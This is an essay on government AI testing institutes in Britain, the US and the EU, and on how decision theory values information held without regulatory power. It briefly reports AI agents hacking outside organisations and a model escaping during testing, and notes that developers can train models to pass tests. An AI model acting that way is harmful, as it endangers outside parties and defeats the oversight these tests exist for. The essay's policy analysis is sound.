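# The value of information held by AI institutes without regulatory power

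## What the institutes know and what they cannot do

AI institutes are government bodies that test and study the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Britain set up the first in 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The two best known, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI, have no regulatory power. They cannot block or license a model, compel a company to hand one over, or impose a penalty. They do have technical staff, testing tools, and the companies' permission to examine their models.

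### Two institutes

In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the government admitted its surprise at the release of ChatGPT, calling it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the secretary of state, Donelan (2023), said the new body's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", which is a mission for an observer. Ministers launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to take over from a temporary taskforce. According to Longterm Wiki, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the initials.

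The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown quickly. An early progress report, published when it was called the AI Safety Institute, listed 23 technical researchers. The institute says it now has more than 100, along with £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. According to its annual report, DSIT (2026) put a further £240 million into the institute as part of a four-year research settlement. That averages £60 million a year, so the budget looks roughly flat over the period. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so its staff work for a minister and have no separate legal standing.

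The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar.

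ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI also has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

### Four powers

People who argue about these institutes often confuse four powers. The power to obtain access is the ability to get a model, preferably before its public release, on terms that allow serious testing. The power to publish is the ability to tell outsiders the results. The power to advise is the ability to bring a finding (a result the institute holds about a model) to somebody with authority and have it considered. The power to decide is the ability to determine whether a model goes on the market, on what conditions, and with what penalty for breaching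 them. A body can hold any of these powers in law without using it, or exercise it in practice without a legal basis.

AISI has no statutory right of access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill, an arrangement that came under threat in 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements, with "Lack of statutory powers for model access" second and "Power to stop" seventh. CAISI also lacks statutory access and can test only what companies agree to let it test.

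Neither institute needs a special law to publish research or brief a minister, so their advisory role depends more on practice than on legal text. AISI works closely with the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, relied on the institute's measurements to explain how fast the technology was moving. CAISI has also moved closer to the top of government, though its position is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that findings might now be softened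 or buried to suit the industry. Others thought that proximity would bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both predictions could come true, since an adviser who moves closer to government can become more influential but less independent.

Neither institute has decision-making power. AISI is not a regulator, and the company that builds a system decides whether to release it, as the trade association techUK (2024) told its members when AISI was new.

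The European Union has gone the other way. Its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has had real enforcement powers. They come in stages:

- The office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act.
- If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can request access, source code included, and the request must set a deadline and state the fine for refusal.
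- Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. None of the three articles requires official approval before a release, so even the AI Office is far from being a licensing authority like those that approve medicines.

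So far the AI Office has used its milder tools. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. By then campaigners were urging it to escalate to evaluations, market removal and fines, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter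 #115*.

| Power | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain access | Law: none. Practice: agreements with the major developers | Law: none. Practice: agreements with at least five developers | Law: yes, with fines for refusal. Practice: formal information requests since August 2026 |
| Publish | Law: no special power needed. Practice: regular research and trend reports | Law: no special power needed. Practice: guidance still appears, but reports on models have stopped | Law: yes, within the Act's confidentiality rules. Practice: public outlines of its inquiries |
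| Advise | Law: ordinary role of a government directorate. Practice: close to ministers and the Prime Minister | Law: ordinary role inside the Commerce Department. Practice: informal reporting to the White House | Law: yes, under the Act. Practice: briefings to member states and advisory bodies |
| Decide | Law: none. Practice: none | Law: none. Practice: none | Law: yes, through the Commission. Practice: no reported recall or fine by late November 2026 |

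The AI Office has legal power but lacks the knowledge to match. Christoph judged that its unit for the riskiest models was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller, and cited a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission has since added 38 people. According to the campaigners' letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU has little capacity to check. The institute in London has more than 100 technical staff but cannot compel companies to cooperate.

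### How an access agreement works

Under an access agreement, a developer voluntarily lets an institute test a model, often before release. The practice began in the months before the 2023 summit, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the British institute early access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

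NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the testing works. The developer supplies a model before public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a cyberattack mostly learns how well it refuses. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what the model is able to do, which is roughly what a criminal could get from it after bypassing the refusals.

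Specialists from other parts of government may join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, where officials can presumably use material they could not show a company. Testing and joint research may continue after release. NIST lists the purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and foreign competition.

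The agreements are voluntary, and NIST mentions no duty for the developer to wait for the results, fix what the testers find, or sign again next year. Under the European procedure, by contrast, a request for access comes with a legal basis, a deadline and a possible fine for not complying. A voluntary agreement may still give testers a better look at the model, within limits the company sets, because a company that wants their help has reasons to offer information that a company under investigation would leave its lawyers to handle.

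By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. DSIT gives a British figure of more than 30 models tested. These totals are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations, and they don't show how long the testers had or whether a developer changed anything afterwards.

### What they know

The most obvious product of this testing is measurements of capability. AISI gives models hacking tasks of varying length, meaning the amount of work involved, and records the longest that they complete reliably. Narayan cited results to Parliament showing that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above the trend. Doubling every five months is a little over fivefold growth in a year. Such measurements therefore quickly become outdated, and if an institute lost access for a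 year, its figures would be mostly of historical interest.

The institutes also know where safeguards fail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models by testing them before release. A vulnerability might be a phrasing that gets a model to answer a question it should refuse. It differs from a capability measurement in that the developer can often address it at once, and anyone else who learns of it can exploit it until then.

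Because the institutes test models from many companies, they can see trends across companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister who hears that a closed model has a dangerous skill can estimate from this gap how soon a model with that skill will be free to download. Private researchers could have made much the same comparison, since it requires only released models. The institutes have a greater advantage when a comparison includes unreleased models, which rival developers cannot normally examine.

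The institutes also know how to test models, which is harder than it sounds, and this knowledge stays useful as models change. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which DSIT calls an international reference point. CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

Familiarity with the companies is the hardest of these to put in a report. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches to building models, and says this lets it support their decisions on safety. Several of its leaders came from these companies. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone with that background knows whom to call when a test goes wrong, and has some sense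 of when to believe a company's reassurances. An institute loses this knowledge when the person leaves, so CAISI's recent turnover of directors is more damaging than it looks.

Suppose a tester at one of these institutes learns a week before a launch that a model can break into a well-defended network and that a simple trick gets past its safeguards. The tester can tell the company and a minister, but the institute has no legal power to stop the company from releasing the model on schedule.

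## How decision theory values information

The value of the tester's discovery depends on what somebody can do about it. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines the value of information as the result a decision-maker can expect when choosing with the information, minus the result they can expect when choosing without it. If the two results are equal, even alarming information is worth nothing.

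Three works of the 1960s gave this idea its standard form. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out what a sample of data is worth to a decision-maker in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard brought the subject to engineers in "Information Value Theory" (1966). The statistician I. J. Good then proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the reasoning further back, to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

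### The two formulas

Let *a* stand for an action the decision-maker could take, and *s* for a state of the world, such as "this model is dangerous". She doesn't know the state, but gives each one a probability p(s). L(a, s) is the loss she suffers if she takes action *a* and the state turns out to be *s*. With no further information, she does best to choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

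Loss without information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s)

The sign Σₛ means "add up over all the states", and minₐ means "take the smallest figure that any action gives".

Now suppose she will learn the true state before she chooses. She can then pick the best action for each state separately. Since she doesn't yet know which state she will learn of, she has to average over them:

Loss with perfect information = Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a, s)

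Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the expected value of perfect information. No test, expert or spy can be worth more than this to her, because none can give her more information about the state than knowing it for certain.

Real tests make mistakes. Let *k* be a result the test can give, and q(k | s) the probability of that result when the state is *s*. The overall probability of the result is P(k) = Σₛ q(k | s) p(s). After seeing it, she revises her probability for each state by Bayes's rule, p(s | k) = q(k | s) p(s) / P(k), and chooses again:

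Loss with the test = Σₖ P(k) minₐ Σₛ p(s | k) L(a, s)

The expected value of sample information, as Raiffa and Schlaifer's followers call it, is a decision maker's expected loss without a test minus her expected loss with it. If the test costs money, she should buy it only when the price is lower than that value.

### A worked example

A developer is about to release a model, and a government department has to decide whether to harden its computer systems. The model enables serious cyber harm with probability 0.05. If it does, the harm comes to £1,000 million without hardening and £200 million with it. Hardening costs £60 million whatever happens. All the figures below are in £ million.

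| | Model dangerous (probability 0.05) | Model safe (probability 0.95) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Harden | 60 + 200 = 260 | 60 | 70 |

The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The expected loss from hardening is 0.05 × 260 + 0.95 × 60 = 13 + 57 = 70. So without information, the department does nothing.

With perfect information, it hardens only when the model is dangerous. It loses 260 in that case, which has probability 0.05, and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 13. Perfect information reduces the expected loss from 50 to 13, so it is worth 37.

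Suppose instead that an institute offers a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. The probability that the model is dangerous and the test flags it is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The probability that the model is safe and the test flags it anyway is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the total probability of a flag is 0.135. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 0.04 / 0.135, or about 29.6 percent. The test clears the model with probability 0.865, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 0.01 / 0.865, or about 1.2 percent.

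After an alarm, the expected loss is 296.3 (0.296 × 1,000) if the department does nothing and 119.3 (60 + 0.296 × 200) if it hardens, so it hardens. After a clear result, the expected loss is 11.6 if it does nothing and 62.3 if it hardens, so it does nothing. Weighting these losses by the probability of each result gives 0.135 × 119.3 + 0.865 × 11.6 = 16.1 + 10.0 = 26.1. The test lowers the expected loss from 50 to 26.1, so it is worth 23.9, about two-thirds of the value of perfect information.

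*Economics of Information Systems* (Marschak 1969) gives a quicker way to calculate the same number. Hardening against a dangerous model saves 1,000 − 260 = 740, and a model is dangerous with probability 0.05, so the department can gain at most 37 on average by catching dangerous models. Hardening against a safe model wastes 60, and a model is safe with probability 0.95, so the department can waste at most 57 on average. The test secures 80 percent of the gain and incurs 10 percent of the waste, for a net gain of 37 × 0.8 − 57 × 0.1 = 23.9.

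The test's value depends heavily on how likely the department thought danger was beforehand, and is very different above and below 7.5 percent. At 7.5 percent, the department is indifferent between its two actions, because 1,000 × 0.075 and 60 + 200 × 0.075 both equal 75.

| Chance of danger beforehand | Best action without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
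| 1% | Do nothing | 7.4 | 0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 37 | 23.9 |
| 7.5% | Either | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| 20% | Harden | 48 | 13.6 |
| 50% | Harden | 30 | 0 |

Information is worth most here when the choice between hardening and doing nothing is closest. If the chance of danger starts at 1 percent, an alarm raises it only to just under 7.5 percent, and the department would still do nothing. If it starts at 50 percent, a clear result lowers it only to about 18 percent, and the department would still harden. The test is as accurate in those rows as in the others, but its result wouldn't change what the department does.

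### When information is worth nothing

If the department in the 5 percent case cannot harden, it can only do nothing. Without the test, it expects to lose 50. With the test, it expects to lose 296.3 after an alarm and 11.6 after a clear result, for an average of 0.135 × 296.3 + 0.865 × 11.6 = 40 + 10 = 50. An alarm still raises the probability of danger about sixfold, but the test is worth exactly zero, as perfect information would be.

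In general, suppose an action a* is best both without the information and after every result the test can give. The loss with the test is then Σₖ P(k) Σₛ p(s | k) L(a*, s). By Bayes's rule, P(k) p(s | k) equals q(k | s) p(s). For each state s, the probabilities q(k | s) add up to 1 over all the results, since the test must give some result. The sum therefore simplifies to Σₛ p(s) L(a*, s), which is the loss without the test, so the difference is zero.

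Conversely, if a possible result would make some other action strictly better than a*, the decision-maker can switch after that result and keep a* otherwise, which lowers her expected loss. Information therefore has positive value exactly when at least one result with a nonzero chance of occurring would change what she should do.

A test can be worth nothing even though it carries evidence. Marschak calls such an inquiry "useless" for a given set of beliefs and stakes, and distinguishes it from one that could never help anybody, such as a coin toss. For example, a test might catch 80 percent of dangerous models but clear only 45 percent of safe ones. An alarm would then raise the chance of danger from 5 to 7.1 percent. Hardening becomes worthwhile for this department only at 7.5 percent, so the test is worth nothing to it. The test would be worth something to a department whose hardening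 cost a little less.

Under these formulas, a result can be valuable to someone without legal authority, as long as they have a second action that is sometimes worth taking. For example, an organization can harden its own systems without any power over the developer.

### Free evidence

Good wrote his 1967 note to answer a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from a little evidence or from a lot, and each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so why prefer the figure based on more evidence? Good's answer, as Torsell reconstructs it, is practical: a bettor who uses the extra evidence can never expect to do worse by it, and sometimes expects to do better.

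The proof starts from the fact that, whatever the test result, the decision-maker can still take the action she would have taken without it. She switches only if the result leads her to expect a different action to go better. Her expected loss after each result is therefore no higher than if she had ignored it, so the average across results can't be higher either. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives an analogy with tax. Suppose a government wants to maximize total income and must choose one tax regime for all fifty American states. If it may instead choose the best regime for each state, the total can't fall, because it could still choose the same regime for every state.

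Good's theorem is about expectations, and in a particular case the evidence may well mislead. In the hardening example, the department has a 0.095 probability of wasting 60 on a false alarm and only a 0.04 probability of making a catch that saves it 740. It therefore loses by acting on the test more than twice as often as it gains. The test is still worth 23.9 in expectation, because each catch saves more than twelve times what a false alarm wastes.

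### Comparing two tests

An institute with a limited budget would like to know which of two tests is better before it knows who will use the results. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when that is possible. He called one test more informative than another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever their beliefs, options and stakes. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when one could imitate the second test by adding noise to the results of the first. Economists call the noisy version a garbling. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the full equivalence for problems with two states, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved it for a wider class of problems, with no limit on the number of results a test can have.

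Half of the theorem is easy to see. Anyone with the better test can add the noise herself, and so can do whatever the owner of the worse test can do. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* give a small example. A test has three possible results, which occur with probabilities 60, 30 and 10 percent in one state and 10, 30 and 60 percent in the other. If a coin toss decides which of the outer two results each middle result counts as, the test becomes a two-result test that points to the right state 75 percent of the time and can't be turned back into the original by further coin tosses.

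Something similar can happen to a finding on its way to a minister. Suppose a cautious press office randomly reports a quarter of the institute's alarms as clear results. The department then receives alarms for 60 percent of dangerous models and 7.5 percent of safe ones. The value of the test falls from 23.9 to 37 × 0.6 − 57 × 0.075 = 17.9. By Blackwell's theorem, no user gains from this change, even though it reduces false alarms.

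Most pairs of tests are harder to rank. Suppose test B is stricter than the original test, A, and catches 95 percent of dangerous models but clears only 70 percent of safe ones. A is worth 23.9 to the department in the example, and B is worth only 18.1. A second department can harden its systems for 10 instead of 60. Without a test, it would harden and expect to lose 20. A test helps this department by showing when hardening is unnecessary, but skipping it is safe only if the test rarely misses a dangerous model. A is therefore worth only 0.65 to this department, while B is worth 4.7. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so no ranking of the two is right for everybody, and an institute that chooses between them favors some users over others.

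### Accuracy, surprise and quantity

Accuracy, like some other qualities people often praise in information, has no fixed connection with its value. In the hardening example, a test that declares every model safe is right 95 percent of the time but is worth nothing, because its result is always the same. Test A is right only 89.5 percent of the time but is worth £23.9 million. Overall accuracy counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equal mistakes, but a missed danger costs the department £740 million and a false alarm costs it £60 million.

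Surprise is also a poor guide to the value of information. Marschak quotes Howard's complaint that the measure of information used by communication engineers depends only on how probable an event is. If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same information by that measure. An unsurprising result can be the valuable one. For the department with cheap hardening, all of test B's value comes from clear results, which occur about two times in three.

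Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The number of bits does not determine how much the information is worth. Learning whether a model is dangerous is worth £37 million, although it supplies less than 0.3 of a bit on average because the answer is usually no. Learning which of 64 equally likely languages the model writes its best poetry in would supply six bits, but the department could do nothing with the answer.

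A test that supplies more bits about the right question can still be worth less. On average, test A supplies about 0.089 of a bit about whether the model is dangerous and test B about 0.066, yet the second department should pay seven times as much for B as for A. Marschak shows that this can happen because a test that supplies more bits need not be more informative in Blackwell's sense, although a test that is more informative in that sense always supplies at least as many bits. He compares counting bits to measuring banknotes by area, which suits somebody who wants to paper a wall with them. The number of bits does matter to an engineer who has to send a message down a wire.

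### What the theorems assume

The formulas and Good's and Blackwell's theorems describe a single decision-maker who sees the result, chooses the action and bears the loss. With an AI institute, these are usually different people, and whoever receives the alarm is free to ignore it and may have good reason to, given their own stakes. Suppose a company would have to pay the full cost of hardening but would bear only a twentieth of the harm. Against a dangerous model, it would lose £50 million by doing nothing and £70 million by hardening (£60 million for the hardening and £10 million for its share of the remaining harm). Even perfect information would then be worth nothing to the company, though it would be worth £37 million to a department that bore the whole loss.

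The decision-maker must also update correctly. Someone who hears that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models may wrongly conclude that an alarm means an 80 percent chance of danger. If she makes this mistake with the poor test described earlier, which clears only 45 percent of safe models, and hardens after every alarm, she will lose £1.75 million more on average than if she had never seen the test. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that she must know in advance that she will reason and choose well. His counterexample is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence, then picks the worst action available, and so may be safer without the evidence. Skyrms also shows that the evidence need not make anything certain. A glimpse or a hunch is enough, provided she now expects to trust the opinion she forms from it.

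Ahmed and Salow attack the theorem at this point. In their example, a clock has a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and you can judge the hand's position only to within one step either way. You may bet that the hand points to an odd number or that it points to an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you win. Before looking, you should buy neither, since each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If you look when the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so a free look always costs you 60 cents. The example works only if you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you have received, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. It is probably not a serious problem for a test whose result is either "alarm" or "clear",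 because the reader knows which of the two she has read.

Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, so a test that delays an urgent decision isn't free even if the institute charges nothing. Wheeler reports that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, commonly hold that supposed exceptions to Good's theorem merely hide a cost of learning. Delay also makes findings out of date, although Marschak points out that a detailed survey from two years ago may still be more useful than a crude one made today. The crude survey will be more useful more often for AI models, because their abilities change within months.

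The theorem also depends on a theory of choice. Good assumed that an action matters only for what it brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is a sign of. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails under this theory, though few decisions about AI models resemble the case he uses. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would leave a visible $1,000 alone. A player who follows evidential decision theory refuses a free look into the closed box. He knows that after looking he would take the $1,000 whatever he saw, and he regards that as a sign that the box is empty.

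The last assumption is that observing the world doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Abbott asks Costello to keep a match dry, and Costello makes sure it is dry by lighting it. The theorems assume that the state stays fixed while the decision-maker studies it and that nobody else reacts to what she learns. But developers and criminals do react. A developer who knows what the test contains can train a model to pass it, which makes the department's estimate of q(k | s) wrong. An attacker who reads about a weakness before the department has finished hardening can raise the 5 percent itself, and in that case information can have negative value.

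## The argument that knowledge without power is worth little

Critics of the AI institutes often start from the zero-value condition, that a result which changes no action is worth nothing, and conclude that testing without regulatory power is close to pointless. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Information has value only through the decisions it can change.
2. The institute takes no decision about whether a developer releases a model or how anyone uses it.
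3. Nobody who does take such decisions would act differently because of the institute's findings.
4. So the findings are worth little.

The conclusion doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. Britain's Met Office can't keep a fishing boat in harbor, but skippers listen to its shipping forecast and some of them stay in. The value of information depends on whether anybody who hears it would act on it, and only premise 3 denies that anybody would. Premise 2 makes premise 3 sound plausible, because a company that can ignore a warning without penalty may well do so, but the company could also choose to heed it.

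Premise 3 also has to cover defensive decisions, such as the hardening in the worked example. That makes it a sweeping claim, and the findings have some value if even one decision-maker would act on them. A critic could claim instead that only minor decisions would change. That would still support the conclusion that the knowledge is worth little, but someone would have to check whether it was true.

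### Who has made the argument

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the argument most bluntly in May 2024, when AISI was six months old. It wrote that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". By then, three of the four main developers had failed to give AISI the early access it wanted to their newest models. Testers who did get access could usually only send the model prompts and could not see the data behind it. A company could also submit one version for testing and sell another. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to one in which new drugs are tested by the manufacturer's own standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval.

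The comparison proves less than it seems to, because a drug trial would still affect what doctors prescribe even without a regulator. The essay acknowledges that public institutions in other fields produce information that helps regulators enforce the law and helps civil society campaign, although it says AISI would need new powers to do the same.

Some of the essay's complaints concern the quality of the evidence. Developers can train a model on the test questions, and a laboratory result may reveal little about a finished product. A longer study by the same body, covered in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, also found that evaluations were useful but could not prove a product safe on their own. These are serious criticisms, but legal power would not solve these problems, because a regulator with a veto and bad tests would block the wrong models.

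In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) called accountability "the missing link" in the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the American institute a month earlier. The announcement included no consequence for a company that disregarded the test results and no definition of which results would call for action. Haven ended by asking whether the companies would act on testers' concerns, so she left open premise 3, which the British essay had taken for granted.

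*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six arrangements for governing AI against six standards from political theory. It rates AISI "adequate" on accountability, partly because AISI publishes so much, but "failing" on what Rost calls corrigibility, meaning whether anyone outside has the authority to correct, constrain or halt the system. Developers' voluntary commitments get the better grade of "strained" on corrigibility, because companies can change their own models and several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. Rost notes that the grades are one person's judgment. Still, the two corrigibility grades complicate the argument, because they suggest that people with the power to act sometimes do act on evidence. They leave open whether those people would act on evidence from outside.

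In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie answers people who think Britain needs no regulator for AI models because it has AISI. He says that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. This is a good answer to them because it shows that findings are worth more when backed by power, which is all a campaigner for new powers has to show. But it doesn't show that the findings are worth little without that power.

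In the Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's testing of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualized images, as reported in Westminster Brief. This would be strong evidence for premise 3 if AISI had found the weakness and xAI had ignored its warning. If AISI never tested for the weakness, the case shows a gap in what it tests for.

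### What has changed since 2024

Access has improved. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given AISI early access by June 2024, according to Haven. In July 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that developers including Google DeepMind were giving the institute recent core models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The access is also fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request. Critics can fairly cite the episode as proof that AISI depends on favors. It also shows that a request can change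 what the largest AI companies do, although the White House can make a company regret refusing in ways that a testing institute cannot.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has made its criticism more specific. In July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it disconnected from regulatory action. It now wants a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when harm appears. On this account, AISI's findings may be excellent, but the process for turning them into decisions is at fault. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

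AISI seems no closer to getting new powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding functions, the government answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By July 2026 the AI minister accepted that legislation might eventually play a part. Then on 5 December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent evaluation of advanced models before release, and the next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require it. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that the leading developers are in America and China, so Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law alone. Premise 2 will therefore probably stay true of AISI for some time.

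### Knowledge for its own sake

One objection to Premise 1 is that knowing the truth is better in itself than not knowing it. Philosophers who work on epistemic utility develop this idea by scoring beliefs for accuracy, regardless of how anyone uses them. A common measure is the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. If someone gives an event a probability of *p*, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Their expected penalty, calculated from their own probability, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

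The department in the worked example starts with a probability of 5 percent, so its expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The institute's test lowers that to about 0.038 on average. By this measure, the department's beliefs improve by a fifth even if it cannot harden anything.

So findings that change no decision do have value in a consistent sense, but that value is a poor reason to fund an institute. Learning how a fair coin landed cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to zero, about 26 times the improvement from the institute's test. Anyone who would still rather pay for the test must think that danger from AI matters more than coins, and the obvious reason is that people might do something about the danger. Governments do pay for astronomy that informs no decision, but astronomers publish their findings, which stay true. An AI institute keeps many of its findings confidential, and its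 measurements go out of date within months. A ministry that wanted understanding for its own sake would do better to give the money to universities. The British government defended its institute on other grounds. DSIT wrote in 2023 that understanding the risks was a first step, which would "then inform our regulatory framework".

### Information as a symbol

In their 1981 paper "Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal", Martha Feldman and James March challenged the textbook picture in a different way. They observed that organizations collect far more information than they use, and often ask for more while ignoring what they have. One explanation, as summarized by the management blog Eight to Late (2012), is that information signifies competence. Managers who gather a lot of it appear to decide carefully, even if they never read it. Another is that the people who gather information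 are often not the people who use it, so neither group weighs its cost against its benefit.

This could fit an AI institute. After an accident, a minister whose government employs a hundred technical experts can tell Parliament that it was watching closely. Being able to say so is useful to the minister, but taxpayers have little reason to pay for it.

A defender could reply that the public benefits too, because a visible institute makes people trust AI enough to use it. The Commons committee argues that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people and businesses trust it. But choosing whether to use AI is itself a decision, so if the institute's work gives people good grounds for trust, its information improves their decisions and premise 1 already counts that value. If people trust AI only because the institute exists, while nobody acts on what it finds, they may drop precautions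 they should have kept. Symbolic value therefore can't justify the budget by itself. The pattern that Feldman and March described also supports the critics, since organizations that routinely ignore their own information may well ignore an institute's.

### Formal and real authority

Premise 2 is legally true. In practice, its truth depends on who controls a decision when the person with the right to make it knows less than her adviser. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

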